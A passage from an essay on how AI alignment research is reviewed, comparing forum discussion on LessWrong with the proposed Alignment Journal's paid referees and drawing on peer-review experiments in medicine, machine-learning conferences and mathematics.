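Another commenter explained the difficulty with two fair coins. Someone scores 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if the first lands tails and the second heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If we learn that the second coin landed heads, a score of 3 is impossible. The second coin doesn't affect the first, so the chance of a 1 stays at 50% and the chance of a 2 rises to 50%, whereas sharing out the lost 25% in proportion would give 67% and 33%. Similarly, evidence that rules out the highest requirements for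 computing power might leave the chance of a very low requirement unchanged. Kokotajlo thought this made a fair amount of sense, but still considered it overconfident to put so much probability just below a trillion.

The review's main objection was therefore largely a misreading, but the debate it started raised a real question about Kokotajlo's reasoning. At a journal, he could have corrected the misreading in his response to the referees, and readers would never have seen it. When LessWrong reviewed its 2021 posts, an organiser gave the three reviewers a prize for examining the scenarios closely, but agreed that they had not described the argument fairly. Kokotajlo supported the prize.

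Perret wrote the second review, which was published in June 2021 and covered a research agenda by Abram Demski. Demski wanted machines to learn norms as people learn a language, from imperfect feedback and without a perfect standard to copy. They would also have to use further feedback, which might be wrong too, to learn which feedback to trust. Perret objected that language is an awkward example because it has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists, for instance, follow different rules about facts. Perret also recommended moving the technical final section to a separate post. He had tried to understand the whole post before criticising it, and his comments were the kind a good referee makes.

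### Shah's doubts about forum reviewers

In the winter of 2022–23, a member of LessWrong's team posted *Review AI Alignment posts*, which asked alignment researchers to use the site's annual review as a trial for something better. It named Rohin Shah among the people who had wanted more review. Shah replied that he had mixed views. He often found alignment posts confused or poorly argued, but he thought reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, and he did not expect them to.

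Shah wanted reviewers to check details, to help him decide how far to trust a result without checking everything himself. But he expected them to repeat old disagreements about whether the research was worth doing. He thought forum comments were already poor on details, and typical commenters did not seem "familiar enough with ML [machine learning] to judge details in ML papers".

One reader answered that reviewers do not have to be better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah agreed that he had overstated his case, but he still did not expect reviewers to catch much. He wrote detailed comments himself, though, and gave other authors feedback in private. He estimated that making that feedback public might take ten times as much work, because strangers would have to understand it and he would hold himself to a higher standard.

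Shah's prediction was about typical commenters, and it fits the review of Kokotajlo's post better than it fits the response to Turner's theorem. But the people who found the problems with Turner's work, including Shah, were not typical commenters, and a forum cannot assign such people to review a post.

An organiser suggested that detailed reviews might be most useful soon after publication, and broader ones two years later. This is a good reason not to rely on the annual review to find errors. The annual review did not cover posts from January 2018 until almost two years later, and by then other people could have built on any mistakes in them.

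In an earlier discussion about reviewing alignment research, one researcher pointed out that hardly anyone from the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind took part in the Alignment Forum. He thought that having the forum's regulars rate those teams' papers would be a little like having biologists decide which physics papers to publish.

### A journal with paid referees

In reply to the same appeal, another researcher proposed a journal that would pay for thorough reviews and return them within about two weeks. In 2026 Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced a similar journal, the Alignment Journal. They argued that forums were fast but only the most popular work there received expert attention, while conferences favoured short-term performance gains and rushed their referees.

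The journal has eight senior editors, who decide what to publish and hear appeals. They include Vanessa Kosoy and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT. Paul Christiano is one of seven advisers. An author who thinks a decision is unfair can appeal to a board of named people, which nobody could do on SL4.

Referees stay anonymous during review and argue with the authors in private. If the journal accepts the paper, it publishes the referees' names by default. The founders hope that privacy will make people more honest and that naming referees later will discourage lazy work. But a referee who gets a good paper rejected for bad reasons remains anonymous. The journal lists the papers under review on its website and lets any researcher volunteer to referee one, so it keeps some of a forum's ability to attract people who are already interested.

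Each published paper also comes with a "reviewer abstract", in which a referee explains its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. Authors do not have to agree with it, but they can withdraw the paper if they and the editors cannot settle on the wording. The founders had already tried this with the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. In one paper there, Demski proposed a definition of a "fair" decision problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares had needed for their claim that functional decision theory does better than its rivals. In the reviewer abstract, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann warned that the theorems relied on strong assumptions, that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic, and that the framework was of limited use for choosing between Demski's preferred type of theory and its competitors.

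Rejected papers get no such abstract. On a forum, the objections to a bad post stay visible below it, but a journal's readers may never learn why it rejected a paper. Under the tentative plan, referees may publish their comments separately.

### What a referee would earn

The founders' starting formula pays a referee $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices, and doubles this if the review is excellent. A referee earns another $100 for each week before the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. For a 20-page paper, this gives:

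| | Standard review within three weeks | Excellent review within two weeks, with abstract |
|---|---|---|
| $100 + 20 × $20 | $500 | $500 |
| Quality bonus | $0 | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

The formula rewards quality more than speed, because an excellent rating is worth as much as finishing five weeks early, which is impossible with a four-week deadline. The founders suggested that editors, other referees or the authors might judge a review's quality, but if authors have a say, a referee who finds a fatal flaw may be risking $500.

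ODYSSEY paid less, with $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and $100 for the abstract. With two or three referees per paper, the average cost was about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but referees were slow to respond after the conference. The founders had feared quarrels over the abstracts but saw very few.

The trial is weak evidence that paying referees works. It had no unpaid group for comparison, and the conference deadline may explain why the first reports were quick. When the founders described the trial, they had not yet paid the referees or asked them what they thought of the scheme.

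### What the journal will publish

The Alignment Journal judges papers on whether they are correct, whether they improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and whether they are the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. It seeks claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, such as theorems or arguments "precise enough to be wrong". It also asks for refutations and failed attempts, which ordinary journals seldom seek.

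The journal's rule on correctness requires authors to put serious caveats somewhere prominent, such as the abstract. This rule might have helped with Turner's paper on power-seeking, which gave some of its most important limits only in the introduction and conclusion. The editors will reject most benchmark papers and position essays without sending them to referees, and are unlikely to consider work on governance or social effects for now. Work on Hibbard's question about who will own powerful machines would therefore still need another venue.

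The founders originally hoped to start receiving papers in April 2026 at the earliest. When they announced the editors later that year, they were inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Even if they kept to that date, two months of open submissions is too short a time to judge the journal's reviewing.

### The case against the journal

The founders expect to spend about $3,000 per paper on referees, so reviewing 100 papers a year would cost $300,000 before staff costs. They compare the $3,000 with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical research paper costs to produce in the United States, to which it would add between 1.5% and 6%. That is cheap if referees find serious errors or save many people from reading a poor paper, but the same money could pay for more research.

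Payment also creates conflicts of interest, because alignment is a small field and editors could reward their friends. The founders admit that outsiders might see the scheme as another way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some government employees and foreign students cannot accept fees, so the journal plans to let them direct the money to charity, which is a weaker incentive. The journal's money comes from donors, mainly the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which paid for the first year.

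Speed is less of a problem than at most journals. The founders eventually want to publish papers about a month after submission, though they did not expect to manage this at first. They also require authors to post each paper publicly before submitting it, so people can read it before it is reviewed. But a review that arrives a month later doesn't help a reader who uses a result immediately.

The objection about duplication is older than the journal. When the researcher proposed paid reviews in the 2022–23 discussion, another user replied that a new venue would divide people's attention, and wanted to pay instead for good reviews on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where researchers already read one another's work. That would be simpler, but it would not give academics a publication that universities recognise, and Shah's doubts about the forums' regular commenters would remain. The journal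 can look for referees outside the forums, but researchers who publish there cannot publish the same paper at a better-known conference afterwards, which is a sacrifice for a young researcher who needs a job.

The Alignment Journal's founders also plan to use AI. They give priority to language models that suggest referees from neighbouring fields, since an editor can ignore a bad suggestion. Models would also look for mistakes that an editor can check before sending a paper to referees. Referees may use AI as they like, but must disclose it and take responsibility for any errors. If the journal supplies an AI review, referees will see it only after submitting their own, so that it does not steer them all towards the same points.

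### A proposed code for safety research

A journal's standards apply only to the papers it receives, but in July 2026 Navaie, an engineer at Lancaster University, proposed a code for the whole field in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie (2026) argues that most AI researchers try to show what a system can do on average, while safety researchers have to show what it will not do in the worst case. Even a system that behaves well 99.9% of the time may be dangerous in the remaining 0.1%.

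The code has eight principles. Researchers should, for example, register their plans in advance, release their code and data, report failures, publish criticism alongside the original paper, and get at least one independent team to try to break any major safety claim. A reviewer scores each principle 0, 1 or 2, and gives the lower score when in doubt. Researchers may withhold dangerous or confidential material, but they must list what is missing, justify the decision and explain how someone could get access. Under this rule, a company that removed evidence from a public report, as Anthropic did with METR's, would have to account for each omission.

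Navaie checked ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but only one met his standard for openness, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. With so few papers, the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28%. Navaie did all the scoring himself, though a larger study with a second scorer is under way.

The result on independent checks counts only outside audits that took place before publication, since a new paper can't cite later ones. Most criticism on a forum arrives after publication, so the result is less damning than it looks. It shows that researchers seldom arrange hostile tests before they publish, but not how many of their claims other people eventually examine.

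The code also suits experiments better than it suits the arguments that started the field. I.J. Good could not have registered a plan or released data for his argument about an intelligence explosion, though he could have published the best objections beside it, as the principle on criticism requires. Navaie recognises that if only one laboratory adopted the code, it would take on extra work while its rivals published faster, so he wants funders, journals and conferences to require it of everyone.

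## How well forums and peer review find errors

The founders of the Alignment Journal expect paid referees to catch mistakes that forum readers miss. Medical editors have planted mistakes in a paper and sent it out for review to measure how many the referees caught.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, took a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied noticed an average of two. Smith, the *BMJ*'s editor, reported in *Peer review* (1997) that nobody had found more than five and that 16% had found none.

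The experiment tested anonymity by hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and requiring some to sign their reports. Neither condition changed how many weaknesses reviewers found, and the group averages ranged only from 1.7 to 2.1. But hiding the authors' names roughly halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, though the estimate is imprecise. Names also affected the verdict in the experiments on famous authors.

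Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers and three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. They found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some reviewers after the first paper made little difference. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training and similar help and found no effect on the quality of reports, although results varied a lot between trials.

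A reviewer who has found two serious errors may recommend rejection and stop looking, so these counts could understate what reviewers are able to find. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. The error reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, a failure to assign patients to treatments properly at random. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

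Journals usually send a paper to more than one reviewer. A reviewer who finds 2.58 of nine errors catches about 29% of them. If reviewers work independently and all errors are equally easy to find, three reviewers together catch 1 − 0.71^3, or about 64%, and ten catch 97%. The real figures must be lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Schroter and colleagues warned editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about the context of a study. Still, a forum could find more errors than a journal if ten people read a post as carefully as a reviewer would.

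Smith complained in 1997 that nobody had compared peer review with publishing papers and letting readers' letters sort the good from the bad. None of these trials included forum readers, so they cannot show whether a forum would catch more than 29% of errors. Someone could test this by posting papers with planted errors on LessWrong, but they would have to mislead everyone who read them.

The trials also provide little evidence of how well reviewers would find errors in the founding arguments for AI risk. The errors in the trials were standard mistakes in the design of medical studies, which a referee can look for with a checklist, but most of the founding arguments contained no experiments.

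### Two committees for the same paper

Machine learning conferences have tested whether two groups of referees reach the same decision on the same paper. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment at the 2021 conference.

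| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers accepted by only one committee | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if committees had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The acceptance rate in 2021 was 22.7%, so two committees that each accepted that share by lottery would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers. The real committees disagreed about a third less often. They could agree on most papers because they rejected most papers, but different reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted ones.

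Much of the disagreement was about taste. In 2021 the organisers showed senior reviewers the other committee's reports on the 203 papers where the two committees had disagreed, and received responses about 99 of them. In 48% of the responses the reviewer thought the paper was borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

In some of the disagreements, one committee found an incorrect proof, a faulty method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. In two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. A careful referee can therefore miss a problem serious enough to have the paper rejected.

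Accepting only the papers chosen for talks or special mention would not have helped. Of the duplicated papers at the 2021 conference, one committee chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only three in common. NeurIPS accepted Turner's paper on power-seeking that year, so although the paper's proofs were sound, its acceptance was weak evidence that it was important.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half the variation in reviewers' scores came from individual opinion, after correcting for reviewers who were generally harsh or generous. They also checked how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Scores had almost no correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), but rejected papers with lower scores tended to get fewer citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising the best ones. Citations are a rough measure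 of influence, though, and a paper can become influential despite a mistake.

They also warned against treating agreement as the goal. Two committees that both chose the papers with the longest reference lists would agree perfectly but make poor choices. If both committees miss the same faulty proof, that also counts as a success in the experiment.

In future, researchers may not need to duplicate papers to measure disagreement. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates it from the 2017 to 2025 review records of ICLR, another large machine learning conference. With three reviewers per paper, its simulated committees disagree about as often as real committees did at NeurIPS in 2021.

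Referees can now also get a chatbot to write their reports. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that language models had written or substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences held after ChatGPT came out. They did not measure whether those reviews missed more errors. If several referees paste a paper into the same chatbot, they may agree more often because they all miss the same errors. A repeat of the NeurIPS experiment could then show less disagreement even if the reviewing had become worse.

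### A claimed proof taken apart in public

The best-known success of open review online began on 8 August 2010, when a computer scientist's blog post, *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP?* (Lipton, 2010), reported that Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, claimed to have solved the most famous problem in computer science. The problem is whether P, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, is different from NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. A completed sudoku is easy to check, but there may be no quick way to solve very large ones. Deolalikar claimed to have proved that the two classes are different. A correct proof would have earned him a million-dollar prize.

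By 10 August the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields Medal winners, were helping to organise the checking with Gil Kalai, Ken Regan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Lipton, *Update on Deolalikar’s Proof that P≠NP*, 2010). Deolalikar answered questions by email and revised his paper several times. On 12 August Lipton's blog published a letter from Neil Immerman, a leading expert on finite model theory, a branch of logic that the proof relied on. Immerman pointed out two flaws that Lipton thought extremely damaging (Lipton, *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar’s Proof?*, 2010). Three other specialists, Albert Atserias, Anuj Dawar and Steven Lindell, had already made very similar objections in the blog's comments (Urquhart, *P NP buzz*, 2010).

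A commenter, Ryan Williams, raised a more general problem. Deolalikar tried to show that a certain kind of puzzle is hard by studying how its solutions are arranged. But much easier problems can have solutions arranged in similar ways, so the same reasoning would show that those are hard too. Aaronson, in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, gave this as the first reason the proof failed and the flaws Immerman found as the second. Deolalikar had still not withdrawn his claim, but other researchers largely agreed that the proof was fatally flawed, probably before a journal would have found referees.

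This was possible partly because the problem was famous and experts wanted to know the answer. They usually groan when they receive such a proof, according to Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review*, but Deolalikar had published research before and his paper contained new ideas. The proof drew on several specialties, and people from each read it at the same time. Immerman and the three commenters found much the same flaws, so the result did not depend on any one person taking part.

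The experts also agreed on what would count as a mistake. In *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof* (Lipton, 2010), Tao asked separately whether the proof worked after minor changes and whether it could work after major ones. Deolalikar therefore could not defend the original claim by promising a better version, and critics could not dismiss his whole approach because of a small error.

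Lipton reported in *The P≠NP "Proof" Is One Week Old* (2010) that the comment thread on Deolalikar's claimed proof had passed 250 entries by 15 August. Few papers on AI safety could attract so much attention. MIRI's *Asymptotic Convergence* had been online for months before a reviewer hired by Open Philanthropy found the gaps in its proof. Deolalikar's case is also well known because the checking worked, and faulty proofs that nobody reads don't get news coverage.

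Specialists reading line by line have found serious errors in proofs, both on forums and when reviewing for journals and funders. The NeurIPS experiment shows that conference referees sometimes miss such errors. Nobody knows how often forum readers miss them, because errors that nobody notices can't be counted.

### Agreeing about arguments

Errors in conceptual arguments are harder to count, because people have to agree that something is an error. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) examines whether experts can agree on the quality of objections even if they disagree about the conclusions. It contains 951 critiques of short texts about philosophy, AI safety, politics and other subjects. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several measures, including how central the disputed point was and how successfully the critique attacked it.

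One text supposedly derives a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique was that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Another critique was that the second premise contains the hidden moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. It scored between 0.95 and 1. The two objections sound similar, and a hurried reader might upvote either. Claude Opus 4, an AI model from 2025, gave the first one 0.9.

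To test agreement, four people separately rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed their scores for seven or eight hours in meetings, and further in writing. In all but three of their large disagreements, they brought the scores to within 0.3 of each other. Often two raters had interpreted a text differently or disagreed about how much detail an objection needed. They could agree on how strong an objection was even when they held opposite views about the conclusion. Schwarz had also tried to keep his assessment of the argument separate from his view of the conclusion when he refereed the paper on functional decision theory.

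This is encouraging for forums, where people can discuss a misunderstanding until they clear it up. But the meetings took about nine minutes per critique with everyone present, and the texts were mostly short. Four of the six raters had helped create the dataset, so outsiders might have agreed less. People who agree can also share a mistake, as many forum readers did about the coherence theorems.

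The best model tested, GPT-5, was not far behind the raters. On a combined measure of error, it differed from the raters' final average by 0.17, while their first attempts differed by 0.08 to 0.13. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so newer models may do better.

### Choosing between safety proposals

Referees and funders also have to decide which work is worth doing, and experts on AI safety agree much less about this. To test whether AI models could make such choices, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, first measured how well people make them. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for safety experiments and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

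The test measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. Before discussion they matched 53% of the time, little better than chance, and after discussion they matched 49% of the time overall. Only the judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion did clearly better, at 68%.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with these choices 77% of the time. This is often the figure to compare with the models' results, but it covers only the clearest cases. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

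Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix such mistakes. In another 23% they had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. More careful reading would not settle those disagreements.

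A commenter on LessWrong's *TASTE* thread calculated that each researcher spent only about ten minutes on a proposal, including discussion, and thought this was too little time to form a considered opinion. The *BMJ* reviewers spent nearly two hours on a paper. With that much time, the safety researchers would probably have misread fewer proposals and might have agreed more often. They were also predicting the value of work that nobody had done yet, which is harder than judging a finished paper.

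Even so, an author should not give much weight to one referee's opinion that a safety project is unimportant. These results support Shah's view that reviewers are most useful when they check details. They also suggest that Open Philanthropy's day-long meeting in 2016 was sensible, because it gave the advisers more time to find out whether they disagreed about MIRI's results or about what future AI would be like.

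### The case for abolishing review before publication

If referees miss most planted errors and accept papers that other referees would reject, journals might do better to publish first and let readers judge. The philosophers Heesen and Bright want to abolish review before publication. They argue that scientists would then share their results sooner and save the time they now spend on refereeing and resubmitting papers. Journals could still pick out good papers after publication. Heesen and Bright also argue that there is little evidence that peer review sorts good work from bad, so abolishing it would save time without giving up any demonstrated benefit. Their argument does not require open discussion to be better at finding errors.

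In a later paper with Marcus Arvan, they go further and argue that a crowd of readers would judge papers more accurately than referees do. They rely on versions of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. If each reader independently has a 60% chance of judging a paper correctly, the majority view among three readers is right 65% of the time, and among 25 readers, 85% of the time.

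The same theorem implies that larger crowds are less reliable when most of their members are likely to be wrong. If each reader has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 25 is right just 15% of the time. This could easily happen with a technical question, such as whether Joyce's theorem applies to functional decision theory. Forum readers also see one another's votes, so they do not judge independently. In the Deolalikar case, a few specialists settled the matter by explaining what was wrong, rather than by counting opinions, and other people could check their explanations.

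The best reply to Heesen and Bright is that a crowd may provide more readers per paper on average but leave many papers with none, as happened to almost half of those in *Nature*'s trial. A journal has to find referees for every paper it considers seriously, including those by unknown authors. Without that requirement, readers would probably give even more attention to authors who are already famous. Heesen and Bright acknowledge this difficulty with their proposal. They also consider the objection that outsiders would lose the certification journals provide, but the planted errors suggest that this certification is worth less than most outsiders suppose.

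The reply is a good argument for assigning readers to papers, but not for keeping a paper private until those readers have finished. An editor could commission reviews of work that is already online, as Open Philanthropy did with *Asymptotic Convergence*.
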